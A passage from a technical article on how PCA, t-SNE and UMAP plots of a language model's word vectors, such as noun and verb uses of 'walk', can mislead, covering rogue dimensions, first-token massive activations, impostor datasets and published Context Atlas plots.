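They tested it by comparing the models' word similarities with people's ratings. Standardising improved the match in every layer except BERT's early ones and did better than the three alternatives they tried. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary most. Another alternative, deleting the first few principal components, would be a bad idea for a single word, since one of those components may separate its noun uses from its verb uses.

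The means and standard deviations can come from a large sample of ordinary text, as theirs did, or from the case sample, meaning the chosen word's own sentences. Using the case sample gives every coordinate the same variance, so one that hardly changes between uses of "walk" counts as much as one that changes a lot. Ordinary text therefore seems the better source.

However, word similarity is not the same as part of speech, and standardising doesn't always make the categories stand out more. Houghton and colleagues found that rescaling made almost no difference in models trained on a small corpus of child-friendly text, but in the largest Pythia model it cut the share they attributed to category by nearly a third. A careful study would show the plot both with and without rescaling.

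Newer models have rogue dimensions too. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found between 4 and 38 in the last layer of each of eight models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen and Mistral. They counted a coordinate if its value was among the most extreme 1 per cent for at least half of the inputs. Setting these coordinates to zero reduced next-word accuracy from 49.2 to 41.8 per cent in Llama and from 49.9 to 32.2 per cent in Qwen, but barely changed it in two of the other models. Timkey and van Schijndel had reported that removing the rogue dimensions of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the models' predictions. In most of the eight newer models, these coordinates raise the probability of very common words such as "the". An axis in a last-layer plot of "walk" might therefore sort the occurrences by how likely a common word is to come next.

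### The first token of a text

Current left-to-right models have a more extreme problem that affects only a few tokens. In an early layer, a few coordinates of the first token's vector jump to values that can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. Researchers call these massive activations.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tested seven Llama and Qwen models by placing each vocabulary entry at the start of a text. In each model, more than 98 per cent of the entries produced the jump there, but they rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and line breaks can also produce it. The large values appear in the early layers and disappear near the last one. In Qwen3-8B they last from layer 7 of 36 almost to the final layer, so they cover the middle layers where a researcher would normally look for grammar. According to *A Single Layer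 to Explain Them All* (2026), the jump happens abruptly within one layer. It doesn't seem to depend on meaning. When Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, fed Llama-3.2-1B strings of five random tokens with no start marker, the first token still jumped, to values that can reach about 400 in this model.

One such vector is enough to ruin a plot. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that a single very long vector forces one direction to dominate the whole set. Their theorem concerns vectors before centring, but centring doesn't help. Take 200 occurrences of "walk", of which 199 have vectors of length 10 and one has length 1,000. The sum of squared distances from the mean along the direction of the outlier is about

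$$\frac{199}{200} \times 1{,}000^2 = 995{,}000$$

whereas the other 199 vectors contribute at most 19,900 in all directions together. The first component therefore holds about 98 per cent of the variance, and the plot shows one point on the far right and a smudge on the left.

That plot is obviously broken, but one with several first-token occurrences would be more misleading. After the jump, the vectors of different first tokens point in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities close to 1 in Llama 2 7B. Most of these occurrences would be verbs, because they would begin commands. They would form a tight group far from everything else, and a reader could easily attribute this to grammar when the cause is their position.

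One way to prevent this is to leave out the first token, as Ning and colleagues do in most of their plots. If the model has a beginning-of-text marker, keeping it moves "Walk" to the second position, where the jump is rare. Putting another sentence in front has the same effect and also gives a left-to-right model some context. Scaling every vector to length 1 stops long vectors from dominating, but the first tokens would still point in a shared direction of their own.

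Future models may not have this problem. Sun and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that an extra normalisation step cut the largest value from 3,818 to 520, or to 92 in another version, without making predictions worse. With an unfamiliar model, it makes sense to sort the sample's vectors by length and check the longest few.

### What PCA calculates

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the vectors of the $n$ occurrences, standardised or not. PCA first centres them by subtracting their mean $\bar{x}$. It then computes the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together:

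$$C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})(x_i - \bar{x})^{\top}$$

For a direction $u$, written as a vector of length 1, the position of occurrence $i$ along $u$ is $u \cdot (x_i - \bar{x})$, and the variance of these positions is $u^{\top} C u$. The first axis of the plot is the direction for which this variance is largest.

Finding it takes no trial and error. A covariance matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$, directions that the matrix only stretches, so that $C u_j = \lambda_j u_j$. The stretching factors, or eigenvalues, run from the largest, $\lambda_1$, downwards. Any direction $u$ is a combination $\sum_j c_j u_j$ whose squared coefficients add up to 1, and its variance works out as

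$$u^{\top} C u = \sum_j c_j^2 \lambda_j$$

This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it can't exceed the largest one, and it equals $\lambda_1$ when $u = u_1$. The first axis is therefore $u_1$. The same argument, restricted to directions perpendicular to $u_1$, gives $u_2$ as the second axis. Each occurrence then has the plot coordinates

$$y_i = \big(u_1 \cdot (x_i - \bar{x}),\; u_2 \cdot (x_i - \bar{x})\big)$$

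and the share of the variance that the plot retains is $(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2) / \sum_j \lambda_j$. Most programs print this figure, and it should appear next to the plot.

Centring matters more for these vectors than for most data. Without it, PCA uses the matrix $C + \bar{x}\bar{x}^{\top}$ in place of $C$. If the mean is long, as it is when all the vectors lie in a narrow cone, the first axis points roughly towards the mean and shows what the occurrences have in common instead of how they differ. Ning and colleagues skip centring to keep the origin in view, but for uses of a single word this would waste an axis.

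Ethayarajh reported that the first principal component explains, on average, less than 5 per cent of the variance in a word's vectors. This figure can't be compared with the percentages on the axes of an ordinary PCA plot, because the paper's formula doesn't centre the vectors and the figure is what remains after subtracting the share that a first component explains for random words.

Each axis is an unnamed mixture of hundreds of coordinates. Its sign is arbitrary, so two programs may draw mirror images of the same plot. PCA doesn't use the noun and verb labels, which are added as colours after the points are in place. The plot is useful as evidence because PCA can't have arranged the points to fit the labels.

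### A category that PCA misses

PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, and these need not be the ones that separate nouns from verbs. Suppose that the vectors of "walk" have only three coordinates, which vary independently. The first reflects the topic of the sentence and has a variance of 9. The second reflects the word's position and has a variance of 4. The third reflects category. It is about −0.5 for nouns and +0.5 for verbs, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each group. With equal numbers of each, its variance is $0.5^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.2525$. The covariance matrix is

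$$C = \begin{bmatrix} 9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.2525 \end{bmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are the three coordinate axes, so the plot shows topic against position. It retains $13 / 13.2525$ of the variance, or 98 per cent, but the noun and verb points overlap completely because neither topic nor position is related to category in this example. The third coordinate, which accounts for the discarded 2 per cent, separates nouns from verbs perfectly. A boundary at 0 on that coordinate is ten standard deviations from the mean of either group.

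Category would reach the second axis only if its variance were above 4. By the formula for balance, the noun and verb averages would have to be more than 4 units apart, instead of 1, if nouns and verbs were equally common, and more than about 6.7 units apart if only a tenth of the occurrences were verbs. The choice of sentences can also move category to an earlier axis. If every sentence were about dogs and had "walk" as its third word, the variances of 9 and 4 would shrink, and category might move to the first axis without any change in the model. Plots made from short, similar sentences are therefore likely to separate nouns from verbs more clearly than plots made from natural text.

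Standardising the coordinates would not solve this problem. In this toy example, it would give all three coordinates a variance of 1, which would make the choice of plane arbitrary. In a real model, topic and category are probably each spread over many coordinates, and rescaling each coordinate separately would not change which difference is larger.

A better precaution is to look beyond the first two components. Ning and colleagues keep six components in some analyses and plot all 15 pairs of them. In the toy example, any plot that included the third component would show two clean groups.

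### Why a gap is evidence and an overlap is not

A clean gap in a PCA plot guarantees a gap between the original vectors. Take a noun and a verb with vectors $x$ and $x'$ and plotted points $y$ and $y'$. The difference $x - x'$ has one part that lies in the plane of the plot and another part, $r$, at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem,

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 = \lVert y - y' \rVert^2 + \lVert r \rVert^2$$

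Since $\lVert r \rVert^2$ can't be negative, two vectors are always at least as far apart as their points in the plot. If every noun point is at least 3 units from every verb point, the same is true of the vectors.

A line that divides the plot also carries over. Suppose that all the nouns satisfy $a \cdot y < c$ and all the verbs $a \cdot y > c$. Let $U$ be the matrix whose two columns are $u_1$ and $u_2$, so that $y = U^{\top}(x - \bar{x})$. Then

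$$a \cdot y = (Ua) \cdot (x - \bar{x})$$

If $w = Ua$, the equation $w \cdot x = c + w \cdot \bar{x}$ describes a hyperplane in the full space, the kind of flat boundary that a linear probe uses. Each vector is as far from the hyperplane as its point in the picture is from the line, and on the same side.

Neither argument works in reverse, because points that coincide in the plot may still be far apart in the discarded part $r$, as they are in the toy example. Mossing's plots of "pack" include a milder case. When BERT's input vectors were joined with those of the neighbouring words, the noun and verb groups met at the edges in the first two components, but an axis fitted to the labels separated them perfectly. An overlap in a PCA plot is therefore no evidence that the model fails to distinguish the two uses.

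A gap proves that a flat boundary exists between the categories, but not that each occurrence's nearest neighbours share its category. The vectors may spread widely in the discarded dimensions, so two nouns can be further apart than a noun and a verb. If the vectors were standardised, the distances refer to the standardised vectors, although the boundary is still flat for the original ones. If they were scaled to length 1, a boundary still exists for the original vectors, but it is generally a cone. The guarantee covers only the sentences in the sample, because occurrences in new sentences could fall in the gap.

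In a small sample, a straight line may also separate nouns from verbs by chance. A line can divide 20 points in a plane in at most 382 ways, counting a swap of sides as a different way, and there are 184,756 ways to label ten of the points as nouns and ten as verbs. A line would therefore separate random labels at most about 0.2 per cent of the time. But a researcher who looks at 15 pairs of components in each of 13 layers has 195 plots, and the chance that at least one of them separates random labels could be as high as 40 per cent. With 20 nouns and 20 verbs, the chance for any single plot falls below one in 80 million.

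## What do t-SNE and UMAP distort?

t-SNE and UMAP arrange points in the plane so that near neighbours in the full space stay near each other. In doing so they can distort almost everything else: how wide the gaps are, how large and dense the groups look, and how far out the outliers lie. A PCA plot of "walk" can hide a difference between nouns and verbs, but it can't invent a gap. In a t-SNE or UMAP plot, a wide gap may come from a difference of 1 or 2 per cent in the original distances. People use both methods anyway, because they often show groups that the first two PCA axes miss.

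### How t-SNE places the points

The method described by van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, begins by turning distances into probabilities. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors of two occurrences of "walk", the probability that $i$ would pick $j$ as its neighbour is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

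The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point. The user chooses a single number, the perplexity, and the program searches for the $\sigma_i$ that gives every point that perplexity:

$$\text{Perp}_i = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

The perplexity setting is roughly the number of neighbours each point has, since a point whose probability is spread equally over 30 others has a perplexity of 30. Typical values are between 5 and 50. $\sigma_i$ is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones, so a tight group and a loose one look much the same from this step on.

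The effect of perplexity also depends on how balanced the sample is. In a sample of 20 verbs and 180 nouns, each verb has only 19 other verbs as possible neighbors, so a perplexity of 30 makes t-SNE assign some of that verb's neighbor probability to nouns, however far away they are.

The program averages the two directions, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, and defines a matching similarity for the points $y_i$ in the plane:

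$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

The similarity function that t-SNE uses in the plane falls off much more slowly with distance than the Gaussian it applies to the original vectors. With $2\sigma^2 = 1$ and without the normalizing denominators, the Gaussian drops to a hundredth of its maximum at a distance of about 2.1, while the function used in the plane does so at almost 10. Moderately distant points therefore end up much further apart in the plot.

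The stretching is meant to make up for how little room a plane has. Ten dimensions can hold 11 points that are all equally far from one another, but a plane can hold only three. An earlier version of the method used Gaussians for both the original space and the plot, and the many weak attractions between moderately distant points pulled everything into the middle of the plot. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem.

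To find the layout, the program minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of similarities:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Placing two close neighbours far apart adds a lot to the t-SNE loss, because $p_{ij}$ is large and $q_{ij}$ small, while placing two distant points side by side adds little. The points move as if springs joined every pair, pulling them together where $p_{ij}$ exceeds $q_{ij}$ and pushing them apart where it is smaller.

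The original version of t-SNE starts with the points in a tiny random cloud. For the first 50 of 1,000 steps, it multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by 4. This step, called early exaggeration, pulls natural groups into tight, widely spaced clumps that can still move past one another. The function that t-SNE minimizes has many local minima, so a different random start may put the same groups in different places. Many users now start from a PCA layout instead, which at least makes the result repeatable.

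### UMAP's neighbour graph

UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive from a good deal of topology, is easier to understand as a graph and two forces. The program links each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight:

$$v_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij} - \rho_i}{s_i}\right)$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two vectors, $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour, and $s_i$ is a scale that the program fits for each point. The nearest neighbour therefore always gets a weight of 1, even if it is a long way off. After combining the two directions into one weight $v_{ij}$, the program looks for a layout that minimises

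$$\sum_{i,j} \left[ v_{ij} \log \frac{1}{w_{ij}} + \log \frac{1}{1 - w_{ij}} \right]$$

where $w_{ij}$ is a similarity in the plane much like t-SNE's, $1/(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)$ in the simplest case. The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes all points apart.

Computing the push for every pair would be slow, so for each link it processes, UMAP pushes away only a few random points (five by default). *On UMAP's true loss function* (Damrich and Hamprecht, 2021) found that, with this shortcut, the layout reproduces only which points share a link, not the weights UMAP derives for those links. Consistent with this, *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020) replaced the weights with yes-or-no values, and UMAP's plot hardly changed.

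The two UMAP settings that matter most are `n_neighbors` and `min_dist`. `n_neighbors`, which is 15 by default, sets how many neighbours UMAP considers for each point when it builds its graph. A small value can split one loose group into several, while a large value favours broad structure and, like a high perplexity in t-SNE, can connect a rare use of a word to the common one. `min_dist` controls how closely points can be packed in the plane. It does not affect the graph, so changing it can make groups look more or less compact without any difference in the model's vectors.

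The balance of the forces also affects how compact the groups look. According to *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025), UMAP's forces are typically stronger than t-SNE's, and leaving t-SNE's exaggeration on throughout makes its plots look more like UMAP's. Some of the remaining difference comes from the starting layout. *ActUp* (2023) cites Kobak and Linderman's argument that t-SNE does what people value in UMAP if it starts from UMAP's initial layout.

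Even random data can look clustered in a UMAP plot. *Basic UMAP Parameters*, part of the manual for the standard software, umap-learn, plots randomly drawn colours and warns that some structure appears because random points clump by chance.

### The same plot from very different data

The strongest results on what t-SNE can hide come from Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. They rest on a small piece of algebra. Add the same constant $C$ to every squared distance, and the neighbour probabilities become

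$$\frac{e^{-(D_{ij} + C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_k e^{-(D_{ik} + C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\, e^{-D_{ij}/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2} \sum_k e^{-D_{ik}/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the squared distance between $x_i$ and $x_j$. The factor containing $C$ cancels. Since the probabilities are the same, their perplexity is too, and the search for $\sigma_i$ settles on the same value as before. Everything after this step uses only the probabilities, so the layout can't change either.

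If a point has two possible neighbours at squared distances 1 and 4, and $2\sigma^2 = 1$, their probabilities are $e^{-1}/(e^{-1} + e^{-4}) = 0.953$ and 0.047. Adding 100 to both squared distances makes them 101 and 104 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The second neighbour was twice as far away as the first, and is now only 1.015 times as far.

Word vectors could easily differ in this way. Suppose the vector for each occurrence of "walk" has a unique component, such as a trace of its sentence, at right angles to all the rest. If each unique component has length $\sqrt{C/2}$, the squared distance between any two occurrences grows by $C/2 + C/2 = C$. A 768-dimensional space has room for 200 such directions. Two otherwise identical samples, one with large unique components and one with none, would then give the same t-SNE plot.

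Bergam and colleagues measure separation mainly by the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie much closer to their own group than to the nearest other one. They prove in Theorem 3 that, for any dataset divided into groups of at least two points and any fraction $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset whose silhouette score is $\epsilon$ times the original. t-SNE has exactly the same possible final layouts for both datasets at every perplexity. For example, if all squared distances are 1 within two groups and 4 between them, the score is 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance between different points cuts the score to about 0.015 but leaves the possible layouts unchanged.

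Corollary 4 applies this to a plot of two equal groups with a silhouette score of 1 in the plane, the highest possible. A dataset can have any silhouette score between 0 and 1 and still have this plot as an optimal layout, so readers can't tell from the plot how strongly the groups are separated in the original data.

Theorem 5 shows the reverse, that nearly identical datasets can produce different plots. For any two layouts that t-SNE could produce for the same number of points, such as two tight balls and a shapeless cloud, there are two datasets that produce them and whose squared distances, pair by pair, agree to within 1 per cent or any smaller margin. Both datasets are close to a regular simplex, in which all points are equally far apart. When Bergam and colleagues made small changes of this kind to a simplex of 200 points, t-SNE produced very different shapes.

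These proofs show that bad cases exist, using data constructed for the purpose. They matter in practice because distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, and that is when the distortion arises. An impostor dataset built from measurements of 2,638 blood cells also produced a plot that was hard to tell from the real one. For "walk", a histogram of the original distances would show whether they are nearly equal.

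Many people run PCA first and apply t-SNE to the top 30 or 50 components, so the cancellation is no longer exact. In tests on 1,000 artificial points, t-SNE with this step still produced similar-looking plots for data with very different silhouette scores.

### What the impostors keep

Adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change the order of the distances, so each point in an impostor has the same nearest neighbours, in the same order, as in the original. If the ten nearest neighbours of a noun "walk" are all nouns in the original, they are all nouns in the impostor. The AUROC that Mossing used for "pack" would also be the same, because it depends only on the order of the distances. If the impostor is built with the private parts described above, even a flat boundary between nouns and verbs still separates them, because the original coordinates are still there.

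The impostor plot is right that each noun's nearest neighbors are nouns, but badly wrong if read as showing that nouns lie far from verbs. Bergam and colleagues grant that ignoring a constant may be useful when the constant is noise. When they drew points from two overlapping clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, t-SNE's plot kept the two groups even as the original distances became nearly equal.

Linderman and Steinerberger, and Arora and colleagues, proved that t-SNE will separate groups in the plane if they are compact and far enough apart in the original data. They did not prove the reverse, that groups separated in a plot are also separate in the data. Their result also doesn't make a missing gap good evidence against groups, since Yang and colleagues (2021) found real datasets with clear groups that t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning. Those datasets didn't meet the separation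 conditions in the proofs.

In practice, t-SNE has done better than the theorems might suggest. In van der Maaten and Hinton's tests on 6,000 images of handwritten digits, it separated the ten digits almost perfectly without using the labels. They also tested a variant that drew on all 60,000 images. Guessing each digit from its nearest neighbour in the variant's plot was wrong 5.13 per cent of the time, compared with 5.75 per cent when using the nearest neighbour among the original images. But their plots of faces split some people's ten photographs into two groups, often because the head faced a different way in some of them. A plot of "walk" could likewise split the nouns into groups for a reason unrelated to part of speech.

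### One point in the middle

Adding a single point can make clusters disappear from a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed the two groups. After they added one point at the average of all the others, the groups vanished from the t-SNE plot but remained visible with PCA.

In so many dimensions, the points are all about equally far from one another, and their average is only about 71 per cent as far from each of them. A point added at the average therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point. t-SNE assigns it a large share of each point's neighbour probability, which leaves less for points in the same group. The effect grows as perplexity falls. At a perplexity of 1, one added point can make t-SNE unable to distinguish a dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 from one with no groups (Theorem 7).

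On RoBERTa vectors of 2,225 BBC news articles, adding 220 points made by averaging halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. A single point of this kind affected UMAP plots less, although several could change the shape of their groups.

Someone plotting "walk" is unlikely to add such a point on purpose, but may do so by accident if they mark the centre of a group by adding its average vector to the sample before running t-SNE. The centre should instead be added afterwards, at the average position of the group's plotted points.

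A flat plot has no good place for such a hub. If "neighbour" means "closer than some fixed distance", a point in the plane can have at most five neighbours that aren't neighbours of one another, while a point in hundreds of dimensions can have hundreds. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, prove a general version of this limit for any method of drawing. For nearly all patterns of neighbours among $n$ points, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and others apart grows with $\log n$. The same is true of typical patterns with clear groups.

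The result is less worrying for a small sample, because with the simplest setting the general lower bound exceeds the dimension of the plane (3, by the paper's measure) only above about a million points. The paper also cites a stricter result, for recovering every neighbour exactly in ordinary Euclidean space, under which nearly all neighbour patterns on 200 points would need at least 14 dimensions. But that result describes random patterns, and the neighbours of a word's occurrences are far from random. The theorems give a reason to expect some false neighbours in any plot, but they don't establish how many there are in this one.

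### How people read these plots

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers that use such plots. t-SNE appears in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. Drawing on earlier tests, they classed the two methods as suitable for finding neighbours, groups and outliers, but unsuitable for judging distances between points or groups, the density of groups, or how well labelled classes separate. Researchers mostly chose a suitable method for finding neighbours or groups, but they often used t-SNE or UMAP to judge distances, density or separation. In about 44 per cent of the papers, the researchers gave no reason for their choice of method.

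How well the noun and verb uses of "walk" separate is a question about labelled classes, so it is one of the tasks on that list for which t-SNE and UMAP are unsuitable. The review covers papers on visual analytics. Language-model researchers may use these projections differently, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to use them better.

The team also interviewed 12 researchers who use these methods. Eight had tuned the settings by hand to get a plot that was easier to interpret or nicer to look at, with well-separated groups. Four of the eight didn't understand what the settings do. Three researchers used UMAP partly because they feared reviewers would object to anything else.

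One of the main attractions of a t-SNE plot is that the algorithm doesn't use the noun and verb labels. Someone who tries 20 settings and keeps the one where the colours separate best loses this advantage, because they have used the labels to choose the plot. Van der Maaten and Hinton thought it fairly harmless to run t-SNE several times and keep the best map, since the aim is to see the structure in the data at hand. That is reasonable for exploring data, but if the plot is used as evidence that nouns and verbs separate, researchers should fix the settings in advance or show all the runs.

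### Outliers

Jeon and colleagues say t-SNE is good for spotting outliers, citing a user study in which people did this best with t-SNE and UMAP. This is hard to reconcile with a proof by Bergam and colleagues that, in any finished t-SNE layout of a large sample, the gap between one point and all the rest is at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest, however far out the point was originally (Theorem 9; the bound takes that width as at least one unit). In practice, Bergam and colleagues seldom saw a gap above 0.2 times the width.

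t-SNE limits how far an outlier can sit from the other points. Each point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1, even when its nearest neighbour is very far away. t-SNE then averages the probabilities for each pair of points, so an outlier always keeps a minimum total attraction that pulls it in. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest.

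The two papers probably mean different things by "outlier". The user study asked people to distinguish members of a visible group from stragglers, which they can do using a plot of neighbours. The theorem is about points that are far from the rest in the original space. With word vectors, this second kind of outlier is more likely to mislead readers. For example, the very long vector of a text's first token distorts a PCA plot so obviously that somebody will investigate, but t-SNE may place the same vector at the edge of a group, where nobody will notice it.

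UMAP can also place a few points so far out that all the others shrink into a small patch. This happened in some runs when Ning and colleagues plotted vectors from inside Llama. Of the six runs they show, one had the other points badly compressed, two moderately, and three not at all. They had used cosine distance, which ignores vector length, so unusually long vectors didn't cause the outliers, and a full day of adjusting settings didn't fix the problem. Fitting UMAP to 500,000 points produced extreme outliers almost every time, while fitting it to 100,000 often produced none.

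They traced some of the strays in one run. One was the full stop after "Russian Pancakes" in a cookery book, and most of the others they traced were vertical bars in another text. In the plot, the full stop and the bars lay almost on top of each other, but the cosine similarity between the full stop and one of the bars was only about 0.08, close to a right angle. The bars had similarities of around 0.9 with each other. The cause is unclear, though UMAP's weights would allow this, because UMAP gives a point's nearest neighbours high weights even when they aren't near.

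The separation the team cared about, between the outputs of attention and those of the small network that follows it, appeared in every run. Repeating a plot with several random starts takes little compute and filters out accidents like the strays, but not distortions that appear in every run.

### Which readings are safe

*Embryology of a Language Model* is a good example of how to read a UMAP plot cautiously. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used UMAP to plot measurements of how the attention heads of a small model affect its predictions. They note that UMAP loses large-scale structure and draws data as roughly evenly dense even when they aren't, so they restrict their claims to patterns that depend on which points are close together in both the plot and the original space.

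The same rule applies to a single word. The table lists the conclusions a reader might want to draw from a t-SNE or UMAP plot of "walk", and what to calculate from the original vectors for each one.

| What the plot seems to show | Safe to read off? | What to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| These occurrences are neighbours | Yes, as a lead to check | Each occurrence's ten nearest neighbours in the full space |
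| Nouns and verbs are far apart | No | Average distances within and between the two categories |
| The nouns cover a larger area than the verbs | No | Average distance of each category from its own mean |
| The verbs are packed more densely | No | Distance from each occurrence to its tenth-nearest neighbour |
| One group of nouns is closer to the verbs than another | No | Distances between the group means |
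| One occurrence is an outlier, or there are none | No | The vectors with the largest distances to their nearest neighbours |

The neighbour check takes a few lines of code. If the plot puts an ambiguous "walk" among the verbs, the code can print the sentences containing its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. If seven of those neighbours are nouns, the plot has misplaced "walk".

### When t-SNE and UMAP agree

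Researchers sometimes draw the same data with both methods and treat a matching result as confirmation. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), for example, Wen, Zhu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a left-to-right model, 10,000 sums of three large numbers each and took the last-layer vectors at the fifth digit of the answer. UMAP (`n_neighbors` 300, `min_dist` 0.3) arranged the vectors in ten regions by the digit the model was about to write. Within each region, the points formed strands according to the number carried from the column to the right. Wrong answers tended to lie between regions.

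t-SNE showed the same regions and strands. Wen and colleagues call this "strong evidence" that the structure belongs to the model's vectors and isn't an artefact of one algorithm. They add trustworthiness scores, which mark a plot down for showing points as neighbours that ranked far from each other in the original space. UMAP scored 0.995, t-SNE 0.991 and PCA 0.863. The PCA plot showed the digits but not the strands.

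When t-SNE and UMAP show the same pattern, it is unlikely to be a fluke of UMAP's random sampling or of one unlucky setting. But *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) reports that both methods produce practically the same plots as usual when given only a list of which points are near neighbours. They agree largely because they use the same information, so both miss whatever that information leaves out.

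When Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on the blood cells and on the impostor with almost no separation, it drew much the same groups for both, although their positions shifted. t-SNE doesn't distinguish the two datasets either. The two methods would therefore agree in showing well-separated groups even if the data had almost no separation. The trustworthiness score would be the same for identical plots of the two datasets, because it uses only the ranking of neighbours, which is the same in both.

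PCA's failure to show the strands is also weak evidence that the structure is non-linear, although Wen and colleagues take it as a sign of this. The first two components hold only 18 per cent of the variance, so the carried digit could lie along a straight direction in the other 82 per cent. Their experiments suggest that it does, at least partly, because pushing a vector along a single direction linked to the carry was enough to change the digit that the model wrote.

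A check that doesn't rely on a plot supports their claim much better. They measured the cosine distance from each vector to a reference point on its strand in the original 2,560 dimensions, and compared it with the exact amount due to be carried. As that amount increased, the distances fell and then rose in a V shape, as they should if a real strand passes through the reference point. The pattern held for most of the strands and broke down only around the point where the digits wrap round from 9 to 0.

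## What have published pictures of single words shown?

The best-known pictures of single words come from Context Atlas, an interactive tool that Google researchers built in 2019. The user types a word, and the program finds 1,000 sentences containing it in the introductions of English Wikipedia articles. It then runs the sentences through the small BERT, takes the word's vector from whichever layer the user picks, and plots the 1,000 vectors with UMAP (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019, *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*).

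### "Walk", "die" and "class"

The plot of "walk" uses BERT's last layer. Colouring the points by part of speech shows the nouns ("take a walk") in one group and the verbs ("they walk") in another. Coenen and colleagues conclude that part of speech divides the space for this word. They don't report how many nouns and verbs there were or how many fell in the wrong group, so readers have to judge the separation by eye, and this type of plot can exaggerate gaps.

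The plot of "die" has three well-separated groups for three meanings. Within one group, the points are roughly ordered by how many people die in the sentence. "Class" splits into social classes, school classes, class-action lawsuits and the equivalence classes of mathematics. "Class" is a noun in all of these, so BERT's vectors and UMAP can produce separate groups without any difference in part of speech. Two groups of "walk" therefore don't prove that part of speech separates them.

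A word's position in its sentence can also affect a plot. In BERT's first layer, the points for most words with a single sense, such as "happy" and "man", form a spiral ordered by position. Sentences with "happy" as the third word lie between those where it is second and those where it is fourth. But "civil", "class" and "state" have no spiral, and "class" is already grouped by meaning in this layer. Coenen and colleagues guess that the senses of "class" may occur with very different words, or that BERT may have learned that certain words change what "class" means. Mossing later found that the words next to "pack" were enough to tell the noun from the verb, which makes the first guess plausible.

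They also noticed that the groups are often more separate in the middle layers than in the last one. They suspect this is because attention in the late layers goes mostly to the special markers at the start and end of the text, which could pull the groups together. If so, the famous plot of "walk" doesn't come from the layer with the clearest groups.

### The numbers behind the plots

After making the plots, Coenen and colleagues tested BERT's vectors on sense labelling, which means choosing the right dictionary sense for a word in a sentence. They used SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators had marked words with their senses in WordNet, a large electronic dictionary. They averaged BERT's vectors for each sense, then gave each new occurrence of a word the sense with the nearest average. If a word was missing from SemCor, they chose its most common sense. This method reached an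 F score of 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense. The score was a record at the time, but only one point above that of ELMo, an earlier model without a transformer.

*Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues, 2021) lists a 2020 system that soon beat that record, scoring 80.1 on the same benchmark. Most of the gain came from training on dictionary definitions and links between senses. The paper's own nearest-centroid method, applied to frozen models, scored 73.5 with the large BERT and 73.7 with ALBERT, a bigger related model. People agree only 64 to 80 per cent of the time on three of the benchmark's older parts, so a score of 80 is close to the limit of what the labels can measure. Yae and colleagues (2025), cited by Scott and colleagues, found that larger models label senses better.

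None of these scores measures how well a model separates nouns from verbs. A model could separate every noun from every verb and still lose many points by confusing senses of the same verb. WordNet lists 41 senses for the verb "run", for example, and twelve are kinds of motion. The large BERT scored 75.1 on nouns but only 63.2 on verbs, which Loureiro and colleagues attribute partly to how finely WordNet divides verbs into senses.

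Coenen and colleagues also asked whether information about word senses occupies only part of the space. They trained a matrix to map the vectors to fewer dimensions and bring uses with the same sense closer together, and compared it with a random matrix of the same size.

| Dimensions kept | Accuracy with trained matrix | Accuracy with random matrix | Advantage of training |
|---|---|---|---|
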